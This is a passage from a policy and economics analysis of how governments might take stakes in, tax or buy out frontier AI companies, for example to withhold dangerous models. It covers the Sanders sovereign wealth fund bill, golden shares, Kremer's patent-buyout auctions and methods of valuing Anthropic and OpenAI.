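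On 4 March 2026 a federal court refused to suspend the law while the case continued. Musser reports that xAI had failed to show that such general disclosures threatened any trade secret, and that its appeal was pending in June. The ruling does not settle what would happen if a law demanded actual datasets, training code or weights. A government could not then argue that nothing secret was at stake, and would have to rely on advance notice or pay.

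### Germany and China

German law is stricter than American law about how a government takes property and more flexible about control. The German constitution requires a statute that authorises expropriation to set out the kind and extent of compensation. A statute that omits this is void, and the owner does not have to sue for payment afterwards. The federal government can also order the use of a patented invention for the public welfare, in return for payment. Like section 1498, this power allows use of the patent but does not force anyone to hand over unpublished know-how.

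Germany has also taken control of a company without owning it. In April 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the economy ministry placed Gazprom Germania, the German arm of Russia's state gas company, under the trusteeship of the federal energy regulator. The regulator could cast the shareholders' votes and replace the managers, but legal title did not change hands. The government did not nationalise the company until November. A government that wanted to control an AI laboratory for a few months would do better with a trusteeship than a permanent purchase, although a laboratory, unlike Gazprom Germania, depends on a few hundred researchers whom competitors are eager to hire.

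The Chinese government relies more on licences and small stakes than on buying companies. In 2021 an entity owned by state bodies, including one linked to the internet regulator, bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. Since August 2023 developers have also had to satisfy the regulator before they offer a generative AI service to the Chinese public, which gives the state authority over public release whether or not it owns any shares. The stake adds a voice in management decisions, and a company that depends on official goodwill is likely to listen to the director the state appoints.

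### A tax paid in shares

American proposals of 2026 would also have given the state shares, usually much larger holdings than the one in ByteDance. Two law professors, Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, made the academic case for this, proposing that the largest AI companies pay a new tax in stock. *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, by another tax scholar, Avi-Yonah, sets out their reasons. The public would get something back for the data that developers took from the internet. If AI displaced workers and revenue from wage taxes fell, the government would own part of the companies that made the AI. A company can report high profits to investors and low ones to the tax authorities, but not when the tax authority is itself a shareholder. The government would also spend nothing, unlike in a purchase, because the company would issue the shares for free.

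Bearer-Friend and Polcz wanted the shares to carry limited governance powers. Senator Bernie Sanders built on their work but made control central. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* says the public must be able to slow AI down. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) quotes him saying that the bill would let Americans "prevent AI developments which will negatively impact their lives".

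The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, published on 18 June 2026, would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI. The definition covers developers of large models, data centres, AI chips and advanced robotics. Each company would issue enough new shares to give the Treasury exactly 50% of every class. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the government, halving every other shareholder's stake. The requirement would apply again to later share issues, although Sanders calls it a one-time tax. If the company gave its employees 4 million new shares the following year, it would owe the government 4 million more. A company that underpaid would owe 60% instead of 50%.

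Companies such as Google would have 90 days to separate their AI business from everything else. A fund would hold the shares, and each year Congress could spend up to 5% of the fund's value. Sanders estimates that the fund would start at $7 trillion, and 5% of that is $350 billion, or slightly more than $1,000 for each American.

Roll Call reports that the fund could not sell its shares, but the bill's text only prohibits payments from the fund that would require a sale. Either way, the money would have to come mostly from dividends, and Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies are not yet profitable. Avi-Yonah sees this as a basic weakness of the stock tax, since AI companies don't usually pay dividends and a government that sold shares to raise cash would gradually lose its holding.

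### Whether half the votes could stop a release

A seven-member commission would cast the government's votes. The president would appoint the members with the Senate's consent, choosing from lists provided by the Senate majority leader and the House speaker. No more than four could belong to the same party. Members would serve five-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct, though the Supreme Court has been weakening such limits on removal.

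If the government took half of every class of stock, it would get half the votes attached to special shares, such as those held by Anthropic's founders. It could also appoint the directors its shares entitled it to, and they could put public safety ahead of profit without fear of a lawsuit from other investors.

Shareholders do not normally vote on whether to release a model. They elect directors and approve mergers and changes to the company's charter, while managers decide about products. With half the votes, the commission could block a merger but could not elect a majority of the board against the other shareholders' wishes. The likely outcome is a compromise or an evenly split board, which could neither forbid a release nor approve one. The commission could therefore stop a release only if the company's rules already required the board's approval, because otherwise managers could go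 ahead despite the tie.

Abdul for Senate's *First, Do No Harm* (2026), the platform of a Michigan candidate who supported the bill, goes further, proposing that the public choose one more than half of the board seats at frontier companies. The extra seat would let the public make decisions rather than only block them.

A second provision makes the bill considerably weaker as a safety measure. It bars the commission from using its votes in competing companies in any way that coordinates their competitive conduct, or has the effect of doing so. This is a sensible rule against a government cartel, but if the commission made Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all postpone similar models for six months, the companies could argue that it had broken the rule. The government might therefore be unable to impose a joint delay, even though it would own half of every leading American laboratory.

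A laboratory that kept its best model for internal research and sold very little could also stay below the $200 million threshold, however dangerous the model was.

Roll Call judged in June that the bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. Congress has not passed it, and Sanders would have to introduce it again when a new Congress meets in January 2027.

### Tax or taking

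If the bill passed, the companies would sue. Ilya Somin, a law professor, argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* that it would take property without compensation. Stock is private property, he argues, so taking half of it is a taking just as seizing half a house would be. The Supreme Court once found a taking when New York made a landlord give up a small part of a roof for cable television equipment. Somin thinks calling the plan a tax changes nothing, because otherwise the government could take over a house by demanding rights to use the land as a tax. Sanders's stated wish for control strengthens the claim that it is a taking, since control over use is a central part of ownership.

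Defenders of the bill can reply that Congress has very wide power to tax, and that every tax takes property without compensation. The Supreme Court repeated in 2013 that taxes are not takings. The federal estate tax already takes up to 40% of what a very rich person leaves. Defenders could add that under the bill the company creates new shares and investors keep all of their existing ones, although each is worth about half as much.

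This reply has some merit, but it is probably not strong enough to defend the bill as written. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that a programme requiring raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, 47% in one year, to keep prices up was a taking, even though the government could have limited sales by regulation. A demand for half a company's shares looks more like the raisin programme than a tax, because the government wants the shares themselves. The Constitution also requires Congress to divide direct taxes, such as taxes on land, among the states by population, which would be unworkable here. The bill presumably calls its charge an excise on AI activity for this reason, but the amount depends on the company's value, not on how much AI it sells.

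Congress could improve the bill's chances by setting the tax in cash and letting companies pay with non-voting shares if they preferred. That version would look much more like ordinary taxation, but it would remove the votes, and with them any influence over releases that the bill now offers.

If Somin is right, the government could still take the shares if it paid for them. By Sanders's own estimate, that would cost $7 trillion, roughly what the federal government spends in a year.

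### OpenAI's offer and Trump's interest

In early July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had discussed something far smaller, giving the US government a 5% stake in the company. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* values the stake at about $42.6 billion and says Sam Altman wanted every leading American developer to contribute the same share to a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a dividend from oil wealth. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) describes the talks as very preliminary and says a deal would probably need an act of Congress. Investors told Axios that the idea looked like a publicity stunt.

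President Trump had raised the possibility of public stakes a month earlier. Axios' *Trump* (2026) reports that he spoke of "concepts where pieces could be given to the American public" and promised to look into them. People in the industry were talking about stakes of 1% to 5%. Later in June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred to put any shares into a type of sovereign wealth fund, according to Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of potential AI stakes*. But the administration had not decided anything, a promised meeting with chief executives had not taken place, and executives at Microsoft and Meta had reacted coldly.

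In July, Anthropic and the administration both denied discussing a stake with each other, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake*. No deal with either company has since become public. Trump ordered work on a national sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, but Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* cites DeHaven's view that no formal fund exists and that a president cannot create one by executive order.

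A 5% stake would give the government money but almost no control, because it would lose every contested vote unless other shareholders sided with it. A small stake can matter more when the other shares are spread among many owners. CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* notes that a 15% stake in MP Materials, a rare earths mining company, was enough to make the Defense Department its largest shareholder. A small stake is unlikely to bring this kind of influence at AI companies because founders, trusts or large investors hold so much of the voting power.

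As Axios suggests, a stake would give the government a vested interest in decisions about limiting a model's release, but that interest could easily favour an earlier release, since a delay would reduce the value of the shares. For comparison, the administration acquired 9.9% of Intel, the chipmaker, in August 2025, and the shares had risen nearly 400% by the following July. Under the deal, the government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the existing directors on most matters.

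### Golden shares

A golden share, by contrast, gives its holder a veto over named decisions, however little the share is worth. When Britain privatised Rolls-Royce in 1987, it kept a single special share that limits foreign ownership of the company. The US government received a golden share in US Steel, but no economic stake, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company in 2025. The government can block US Steel from moving its headquarters out of Pittsburgh, shifting production abroad or closing certain plants. That September, US Steel dropped a plan to stop supplying steel to its mill in Granite City, Illinois, reportedly after Lutnick threatened to use the veto.

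Avi-Yonah argues that control of this kind matters more than the size of a holding, and thinks the main reason to tax companies in stock is to regulate them. Avi-Yonah considers Bearer-Friend and Polcz's proposal a good beginning, but one that leaves out the most important element, a golden share in each leading AI company. Avi-Yonah compares this arrangement to how governments have controlled privatised utilities, and suggests that AI may eventually need the stronger regulation that the United States applied to public utilities during the New Deal.

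This is persuasive for a safety buyout. Half of OpenAI would be worth about $426 billion at its March 2026 valuation and might leave the government with a tied board. A single share could give the government a veto over publishing the weights of any model that reached a stated score on tests of dangerous abilities, or over offering that model to customers. The company's investors would keep nearly all the profits, so compensation should be far lower than for half the company, though not zero if the veto could stop a product worth billions.

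The veto would have to cover the right decisions. The US Steel agreement covers events that are easy to see, such as closing a plant. A company's internal use of a new model is much harder to see, and a golden share that covered only public release would not apply to it. Because a veto can only block decisions, the government would also need a contract to require testing, better security or access for inspectors. European governments face an additional limit, because the European Union's highest court has struck down many golden shares, including Britain's in the airport operator BAA in 2003, for discouraging investment from other member states.

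The government obtained the US Steel share because Nippon, a foreign buyer, needed government approval for the takeover. An American AI company selling shares to the public needs no comparable approval, so Congress would have to impose the veto by law, or the government would have to offer something in return, such as cash or guarantees for computing or electricity contracts. By Huddleston and DeHaven's count, the administration has acquired stakes in more than 20 companies since 2025, without clear general authority from Congress. Somin considers such deals open to legal challenge too, but less obviously unconstitutional than outright confiscation.

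## Setting a price by auction

Whichever legal route a government takes, it has to decide how much to pay. The company that built a model knows much more about its value than officials do, and has a reason to exaggerate it. One solution is an auction, in which other companies in the industry reveal through their bids what they think the technology is worth. The best-known design comes from Kremer, the economist who wants governments to buy patents and release them.

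The design depends on the difference between an invention's private value and its social value. The private value is what the invention is worth to the company that holds it, mostly future profit. The social value is what it is worth to everyone, including customers who would have paid more than the price, researchers who learn from it and anyone it harms. Other companies can judge the private value fairly well, but they have no reason to think about the social value.

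### How the mechanism works

1. An inventor who wants to sell a patent asks the government to hold an auction and pays the cost of running it.
2. Other companies submit sealed bids for the patent.
3. The government estimates the private value from the bids, multiplies it by a fixed markup and offers the inventor the result.
4. The inventor can refuse, keep the patent and carry on as before.
5. If the inventor accepts, a random draw settles what happens to the patent. Usually the government puts it in the public domain. In a small share of cases it sells the patent to the highest bidder, who pays the amount of the second-highest bid.

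The government wants to release the invention, but it needs the random sale to discourage false bids. If it released every patent it bought, no bidder would ever have to pay. A company could then bid any amount, and a friend of the inventor would bid a very large one.

With the random sale, a bid affects the bidder only if the sale goes ahead, and in that case the bidder does best by bidding what it thinks the patent is worth. Suppose a company values a patent at $100 million. If it bids $120 million and a competitor bids $110 million, it wins and pays $110 million, which is $10 million more than its valuation. If it bids $80 million and the competitor bids $90 million, it misses a patent it could have bought for $90 million. Bidding exactly $100 million avoids both mistakes. This holds for any chance of a sale above zero, though a smaller chance reduces the expected loss from a careless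 or dishonest bid.

Suppose three companies bid $100 million, $90 million and $80 million, the markup is two and the chance of a sale is 5%. Kremer suggests basing the offer on the third-highest bid, which is hard to manipulate. The government could scale this bid up if past auctions showed how far it usually fell below the highest one. Without scaling, the government offers the inventor 2 × $80 million, or $160 million. If the inventor accepts, there is a 95% chance that the patent becomes free for anyone to use and a 5% chance that the highest bidder gets it for $90 million, which reduces the government's net cost to $70 million. The average cost is $155.5 million.

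The highest bidder has a 5% chance of making $10 million. That is worth $500,000 on average, which might not cover the cost of studying the patent. Kremer accepts that such costs could keep bidders away and lower the bids, but expects this to matter less for very valuable patents.

### Why the government pays a markup

A company will do research only if it expects to earn more than the research costs. Suppose a drug costs $150 million to develop and has a private value of $100 million and a social value of $200 million. The public would gain from the drug, but no company will develop it for the patent alone. A markup of two would raise the reward to $200 million, so a company would develop it. A markup of three would raise the reward to $300 million, and a company might then spend $250 million on a drug worth only $200 million to society. The right markup is therefore the ratio of social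 to private value.

The government can't measure this ratio for each invention, so Kremer would apply a typical one to all of them. He infers from studies of research spending that society's return is at least twice the company's. He estimates that selling inventions at cost, instead of at a monopoly price, would raise their social value by about a quarter, which brings the ratio to 2.5. He also guesses that a quarter of research money goes on imitating existing products. If so, original research is worth about a third more than the average, and the ratio rises to 3.33. He uses the cautious figure of two in most of his analysis.

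### Collusion

Kremer considers collusion perhaps the scheme's main weakness. The inventor always receives the inflated price, while a bidder who helped inflate it pays only if the random sale goes ahead.

The example shows why he prefers the third-highest bid. If the government based its offer on the highest bid, the inventor could bribe the lowest bidder to offer $300 million instead of $80 million, which would raise the government's offer from $200 million to $600 million. The accomplice would run a 5% risk of paying $100 million for a patent it values at $80 million, an expected loss of $1 million. Under the third-bid rule, the same bribe would raise the offer from $160 million to just $180 million. To get $600 million, the inventor would have to bribe all three companies, and any of them might report the scheme.

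If all three did agree to cheat, the random sale would be little protection. Every dollar they added to their bids would add two dollars to the inventor's payment but cost the winner a dollar only one time in 20. Kremer adds other safeguards. Bidders would disclose their financial ties to the inventor and pay a deposit, whistle-blowers would receive rewards, and inventors could not buy back their patents. If the government suspected a bidder of cheating, it could pay the inventor only its own estimate of the patent's value and make the bidder buy the patent at the full bid. As a last resort, it could cap the inventor's payment at a multiple of the product's past sales.

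Whether these measures would be enough depends partly on the rules for registering bidders and revealing information. In *The Vulnerability of Auctions to Bidder Collusion*, Marshall and Marx note the common view that second-price auctions are highly susceptible to collusion. They find that such rules can either prevent some kinds of collusion or accidentally help it.

Kremer also argues that a little collusion would do limited harm, because even an inflated price might be closer to an invention's social value than what a patent earns. This argument is reasonable for drugs, but it holds only if patents earn inventors too little.

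### Bidders who know less than the inventor

The inventor's right to refuse creates another difficulty. Suppose an invention has a common value, which Milgrom defines in *Auction Research Evolving* as a value that is the same for every bidder. The inventor knows this value, but the bidders know only that it lies between $2 billion and $10 billion, with every amount equally likely.

The average invention is worth $6 billion, but without a markup, bidding that much would be a mistake. An inventor would accept $6 billion only if the invention was worth less, and inventions worth between $2 billion and $6 billion are worth $4 billion on average. If bidders offer $4 billion, only inventors whose inventions are worth less than that will accept, and the average falls to $3 billion. Bids keep falling in this way until everyone bids $2 billion and nobody sells.

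Kremer shows that the markup can solve this problem by getting the owners of good inventions to sell too. The table applies his formula to the example.

| Markup | Each company's bid | Government's offer | Inventors who sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no markup) | $2 billion | $2 billion | None |
| 1.5 | $4 billion | $6 billion | The half with the less valuable inventions |
| 2 | $6 billion | $12 billion | All |

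This result depends on every value being equally likely. If a few inventions were worth vastly more than the rest, some owners of those inventions would still refuse to sell. Kremer expects the problem to be manageable for drugs, because bidders learn a lot from safety and effectiveness trials, and small biotechnology companies already sell patents to large ones without any markup.

### Inventions that compete or work together

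A company would pay less for the patent on the antidepressant Prozac if it expected the government to buy the patent on a rival drug, Zoloft, and make it free for anyone to use. Future buyouts could therefore reduce what today's inventors receive. Kremer proposes letting the owner of an older patent have it auctioned again alongside the new one, with a single random draw deciding whether both become free or each goes to its highest bidder. A company that wins one patent then never has to compete with generic versions of the other drug, so it has no reason to lower its bid.

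Inventions that work together cause the opposite problem. Suppose two patents are worth $10 million each alone and $100 million together to private buyers, and $200 million together to the public. Once one is free, the other is worth $90 million to a private buyer, so a government that pays double the private value would pay $180 million for it. If bidders for the first patent expect the second to become free as well, the first will cost about the same. The government would then pay roughly $360 million for both, far more than their value to the public. Kremer proposes that the government buy such patents together. A government buying AI technology should do the same, since a model's weights and the software that runs them are worth little apart.

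### Pricing from observed sales

Kremer's auction needs well-informed bidders. *Market Outcomes and Dynamic Patent Buyouts* (Galasso, Mitchell and Virag, 2014) instead assumes that only the inventor knows how much people will pay for the invention. The government learns this from sales over time, then sets its payment accordingly.

Suppose a medicine costs $10 a dose to make. At a price of $10 the company sells 2 million doses, and at $11 it sells 1.99 million. If demand follows a straight line, each extra dollar loses 10,000 sales, and nobody would buy at $210. Buyers' benefit at a price of $10 is the area under the line and above $10, which is ½ × $200 × 2 million, or $200 million. The government can pay the inventor that amount and let competitors sell the medicine at cost. It learns the social value from a one-dollar change in price, so it does not need a typical markup.

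Galasso and colleagues prove that if inventors can't falsify their sales, a government can get as close as it likes to the ideal outcome, in which the price is near cost and the inventor receives the full social value. The proof covers many kinds of demand curve, but only those smooth enough that a small part of the curve determines the rest. The method can also fail if demand grows quickly, because the curve may change before the government can learn it.

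Inventors might cheat by giving secret discounts, so that customers seem willing to pay more than they are. The worry is realistic, since in 2001 three drug companies agreed to a $4.2 million settlement with Wisconsin, which had accused them of manipulating the wholesale prices that determined their payments from a public health programme. Galasso and colleagues find that if such cheating is costly, a buyout can still do better than a patent of any fixed length. The government watches sales until keeping up the deception would cost the inventor more than it gained, and then buys. The costlier the cheating, the sooner the government can buy. Even when faking prices costs nothing, a small subsidy for each unit sold improves on a permanent patent.

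### Whether to trust market signals

Chari, Golosov and Tsyvinski (2010), in *Prizes and Patents*, are more cautious. They assume that competitors can tell how good an invention is once it exists, but that the government can see neither its quality nor whether the inventor spent any money on research. The best policy then depends on how easily the inventor can manipulate the information the government gets from competitors or the market.

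If manipulation is impossible, cash prizes alone are best. The government can ask the inventor and a competitor to report separately on the invention's quality, and pay only if they agree. If the inventor can secretly bribe the competitor at no cost beyond the bribe, the reports are worthless, and the government should rely on patents. A patent on a useless product earns nothing, so it can't reward fraud as a prize can. When manipulation has some further cost, the best policy may combine a prize with a patent, and in the paper's worked example the patent gets shorter as cheating gets more expensive.

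Prizes are safe from fraud if making a worthless product look good enough to win costs more than doing the research. Suppose the research costs $100 million, so a prize has to pay at least that much. If faking a good product costs $120 million, nobody will do it for a $100 million prize. If faking one costs $30 million, a fraudster makes at least $70 million without doing any research, so the government has to use patents for at least part of the reward.

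Chari and colleagues treat Kremer's auction as one way to collect such signals. They warn that inventors could use accomplices as bidders, and that a company whose payment depends on sales could secretly buy its own product. But they concede that their result about bribes may be too strong, because governments successfully support research with subsidies, which suggests that bribes cannot be completely secret.

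The two papers differ over free manipulation largely because Galasso and colleagues assume that the government can always see the true quantity sold. If an inventor can fake prices but not quantities, the government still has some reliable data. For an AI model sold over the internet, even quantities are doubtful. Anthropic found roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts on its own service, which suggests that a developer could also invent customers.

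### Auctioning a dangerous AI model

Kremer recommends his auction mainly for drugs and suggests a private foundation could run the first trial. He says it would not suit industries with too few bidders or where patents protect inventions poorly. Frontier AI has both problems, and auctioning a model that the government wants to withhold because it is dangerous creates several more.

The most serious problem is the random sale. A 5% chance of sale is a 5% chance of handing the model to a private company that intends to use it. If the model's release would cause $20 billion of expected harm, the auction causes $1 billion of expected harm. A government that bought 14 models this way would more likely than not sell at least one of them. It could reduce the chance of sale to 0.1%, but companies would then have little reason to study the model or bid carefully. It could also promise a sale and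 secretly plan to cancel it, but bidders who suspected this would have no reason to bid honestly.

There would also be few bidders, because only a handful of companies have the computers and staff to judge and run a frontier model. The third-bid rule needs at least three of them besides the seller. By comparison, Kremer mentions that 14 firms made one common asthma drug, and any of them could have bid sensibly for a similar patent. Klemperer (2002) lists collusion among the main practical concerns in auction design and warns that some designs deter companies from entering. Both risks are greater when the same few companies bid in every auction.

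These companies also compete with the seller, so even if they lose the auction, they benefit if the government withholds the model, because they keep customers they would otherwise have lost. Each therefore has a reason to bid above its true valuation, so that the government's offer is high enough for the seller to accept. They would not need to conspire, because they all want the government to buy the model. At a 5% chance of sale, bidding $1 billion too much would cost a company at most $50 million on average, which might be worth paying to remove a strong competitor's product.

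Bidders have to examine what they are buying. With a drug, they have a public patent and plenty of trial data. An AI developer could let bidders query a model through a monitored service without giving them the weights, but they could use its answers to distill it. Training methods are harder to show safely, because a bidder has to read them to value them. Losing bidders would then know the secret without having paid for it, the same risk that Daguerre's investors would have faced.

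Sales figures are no substitute, because the method of Galasso and colleagues would require the government to allow the sales it wants to prevent. Even after a release, the value of a training method would be hard to infer from the model's sales. Abramowicz points out in *Perfecting Patent Prizes* that an invention is not the same as a product. A computer contains many inventions, and its sales do not show how much each one contributed. The same is true of a model and the hundreds of techniques used to train it.

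### When social value is below private value

The markup makes sense only if an invention is worth more to society than to its owner. Suppose a model would earn its developer $10 billion, give users another $5 billion of benefits and cause $20 billion of expected harm. Its social value is minus $5 billion, so the ratio of social to private value is minus one half. Using that ratio as the markup would produce a negative price, and nobody will sell a model for that.

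A markup of two would instead pay the developer $20 billion for a product that society would be better off without. Kremer wants the markup to encourage more inventions like the one bought, but here it would encourage companies to build dangerous models. A government buying for safety should therefore pay as little above the private value as it can.

Unfortunately, the markup also gives well-informed inventors a reason to sell. In the earlier example, where inventions were worth between $2 billion and $10 billion, a government that paid no markup bought nothing. With a markup of 1.5, it bought only the less valuable half. If the most profitable models are also the most capable, and so perhaps the most dangerous, the government would miss the ones it most needs to buy. Buying every model in that example would take a markup of at least 1⅔, even though the public does not want to reward their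 development.

The auction also doesn't show the most the government should pay. For the model above, any payment between $10 billion and $15 billion would leave both the developer and the public better off. Honest bids could help find the lower limit, but the upper limit depends on an estimate of harm to people who aren't bidding, which a competitor has no particular reason to know.

### Possible repairs

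One fix is to auction a restricted licence. Whoever won the random sale could run the model only on secure computers and only for approved customers, such as hospitals. Kremer briefly suggests something similar for a different reason: a government could sell a limited number of licences instead of making a patent free. A restricted licence would remove most of the danger from the random sale, but officials would learn from the bids only what the restricted use was worth. If a licence to serve hospitals sold for $500 million, they would still have to guess whether the unrestricted model was worth 5 or 50 times as much.

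Another option is to auction a share of the model's revenue, so that bidders never receive the model itself. A bidder might buy the right to 5% of its revenue, for example. But a withheld model earns nothing, so bids would mainly reflect the chance that the government would release it later. For bids to reflect the model's full value, the government would have to release the model in a few randomly chosen cases, which brings back the original danger. A share of revenue from the developer's existing products would be safe to auction, but the bids would reveal little about the new model's value.

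Both repairs fail because bidders will estimate a model's full commercial value carefully only if they have some chance of receiving that value, and the model has that value only if somebody uses it without restriction.

A government could also change what companies bid. *Patent Auctions* (Abramowicz, 2005) considers awarding patent rights to the company that offers the lowest price to customers, the shortest patent term or the largest commitment to research. For a safety purchase, developers could compete to offer the longest delay for a fixed payment. This would avoid the random sale and the inspections by competitors. But Abramowicz concludes that no single type of bid can capture everything the public cares about, and a developer might offer a long delay for a model it never expected to make much money from. Competition between sellers also helps little when the government needs all of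 them to hold back similar models.

Forcing developers to sell would solve the problem of well-informed sellers, because bidders would not need to fear that a developer was selling only because its model was poor. In the earlier example they would bid the average of $6 billion without any markup, and the government would pay about the right amount on average. But the owner of a model worth $10 billion would receive $4 billion too little and would probably sue, and the government would lose much of the seller's cooperation. The random sale would still be necessary.

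The simplest alternative is to make a single offer without an auction. Abramowicz describes a proposal by Steven Shavell and Tanguy van Ypersele in which the government offers an inventor the lowest amount that the invention could plausibly be worth to society. The inventor can take the money or keep the patent. If the government estimates that amount correctly, it never pays more than the invention is worth to society.

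A government could adapt this by offering a price equal to the lowest plausible benefit of withholding the model. If it thought that withholding would save the public between $12 billion and $40 billion, after allowing for what users would lose, it would offer $12 billion. The purchase would fail if the developer wanted more than that, even if the true benefit were $40 billion. The developer could then release a dangerous model, unless the government also had the power to forbid it, whereas the public still gets a drug, at a higher price, when an inventor turns down an offer for the patent.

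## Setting a price from cost, market value and income

A government that cannot safely auction a model can ask appraisers to value it using three standard methods for intellectual property. The cost method estimates what it would take to rebuild the asset, and the market method uses the prices buyers have paid for it or for something similar. The income method adds up the asset's expected earnings, giving less weight to later ones. The three methods usually give similar values for an office block, but for a company like Anthropic they can range from about $10 billion to about $2 trillion.

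### What a model would cost to rebuild

Finding out how to train a model costs much more than training it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and basic research. A competitor who learned which approach worked could therefore get similar results for a fraction of the original cost.

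An appraiser has to decide whose cost to count. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, according to press reports cited in Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* finds that the company's computing spending is growing about fourfold a year. If training spending grew at that pace, it would reach about $16 billion in 2026. If a tenth of that went on final training runs, as at OpenAI in 2024, Anthropic could rebuild its newest model for at most about $1.6 billion, while a newcomer without its methods might need closer to $16 billion. These are rough guesses from thin data, and narrower definitions of cost give smaller numbers. In an older study of 45 frontier models, for example, Epoch AI counted only electricity and hardware depreciation during the final run.

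The cost method gives an even stranger result for the whole company. Mowshowitz calculates that by October Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Investors had therefore funded only about $10 billion of the cost of building the company, and customers' payments had covered most of it.

Appraisers using the cost method subtract for obsolescence. Suppose a model would cost $1.6 billion to rebuild today, and the cost of reaching the same level of ability halves every six months. A year later, the model would be valued at $400 million. If somebody publishes an equally good open-weight model in the meantime, the original is worth almost nothing under this method, because anyone could download the open model instead of paying to rebuild the original.

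Rebuilding cost normally limits what a buyer will pay, because the buyer could build a substitute instead. This limit does not apply when a government wants the model held back, because the company will not agree to withhold it for the estimated $1.6 billion if it expects to earn more by releasing it. The estimate is still useful as a warning, because the cheaper a model is to rebuild, the sooner somebody can undo the purchase by rebuilding it.

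### What investors pay for the company

Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each in November 2026, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The shares closed at $97.17 on 19 November, the first day of trading, raising its valuation to about $1.75 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). OpenAI has no public share price, but investors valued it at $1.25 trillion in a private funding round the same month. It had sought a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026)). In March, OpenAI's valuation was about $852 billion.

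The price of the whole company also depends on which shares are counted. The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026) included a calculation that Anthropic would be worth only $1.02 trillion at $78 a share. That implies about 13 billion shares, the number already outstanding, while a value of $1.5 trillion at $83 a share implies about 18 billion. The larger count presumably includes shares that the company owes to lenders and employees, which a government buying the whole company would also have to pay for.

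Shareholders usually want more than the market price to sell a whole company. At a fairly typical premium of 30%, Anthropic would cost $2.28 trillion based on its first-day closing price. But the price depends heavily on the date. The shares traded at roughly $82 in late November and above $110 on 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). With 18 billion shares and the same premium, the government would pay $1.92 trillion at the first price and $2.57 trillion a week later. Anthropic was joining stock indexes at the time, which forces some funds to buy the shares at any price. A buyer should insist on a price averaged over several months.

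The government would also get the company's cash and take on its obligations. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and has since raised more by selling shares. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the company's amended filing that its purchase commitments and leases come to about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing.

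These commitments aren't ordinary debts, because Anthropic receives computing in return, but they are a bigger problem for a buyer who wants to slow the company down. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) lists seven large contracts totaling $630 billion, and Anthropic cannot cancel about 70% of that, or $441 billion. If the government did not need this capacity and could resell it for only 70 cents on the dollar, it would lose another $132 billion.

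The share price also doesn't include the value of control. The founders' special share carries a majority of the general votes but has no market price, and a safety buyer might value it more than all the other shares.

### Why comparable deals are hard to find

Appraisers often value one company by looking at a similar one. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and OpenAI had $10 billion. Anthropic's listing price was about 22 times its annualized revenue, and OpenAI's valuation was about 31 times its own. Applying OpenAI's multiple to Anthropic would value it at $2.1 trillion, about $600 billion more than the listing price. The two companies are as similar as any in the industry, yet Anthropic has the lower multiple even though OpenAI's operating loss that quarter was 24 times larger.

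There is even less evidence for pricing a single model. No developer has publicly sold exclusive rights to a leading model. When large companies paid for non-exclusive licences and hired a start-up's staff, they were mostly paying for the staff.

Market evidence also goes out of date quickly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts on new model versions, together with contract discounts, reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. That is under 4% of the quarter's revenue, but it shows that customers are getting newer models for less. The price paid for a leading model in June would be a poor guide to its value in December. The company's share price may not fall when a model becomes obsolete, because investors are mostly paying for future models.

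### What the technology will earn

The income method uses this formula:

V = E₁/(1 + r) + E₂/(1 + r)² + … + Eₙ/(1 + r)ⁿ

V is the asset's value today. E₁ is what the asset earns in the first period, E₂ is what it earns in the second, and so on until it stops earning after n periods. The discount rate, r, reflects the wait for the money and the risk that it never arrives. At a rate of 10% a year, $110 due in a year is worth $100 now.

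An appraiser valuing Anthropic by its income has to start with the cash the business generates, because its reported net loss makes it look worthless. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion in cash, and it had about $3.45 billion left after buying equipment. It reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the same period. Most of that loss came from notes that lenders can exchange for shares. As the company became more valuable, so did the shares it owed the lenders, and it had to record the increase as a loss although it paid out no cash. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) describes a similar charge of $34 billion within the $42 billion loss for 2025.

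In the third quarter, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, which it attributed mainly to $5 billion of computing bought at short notice and $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. Excluding the donation charges and the cost of paying staff in shares, its operating margin was 15%.

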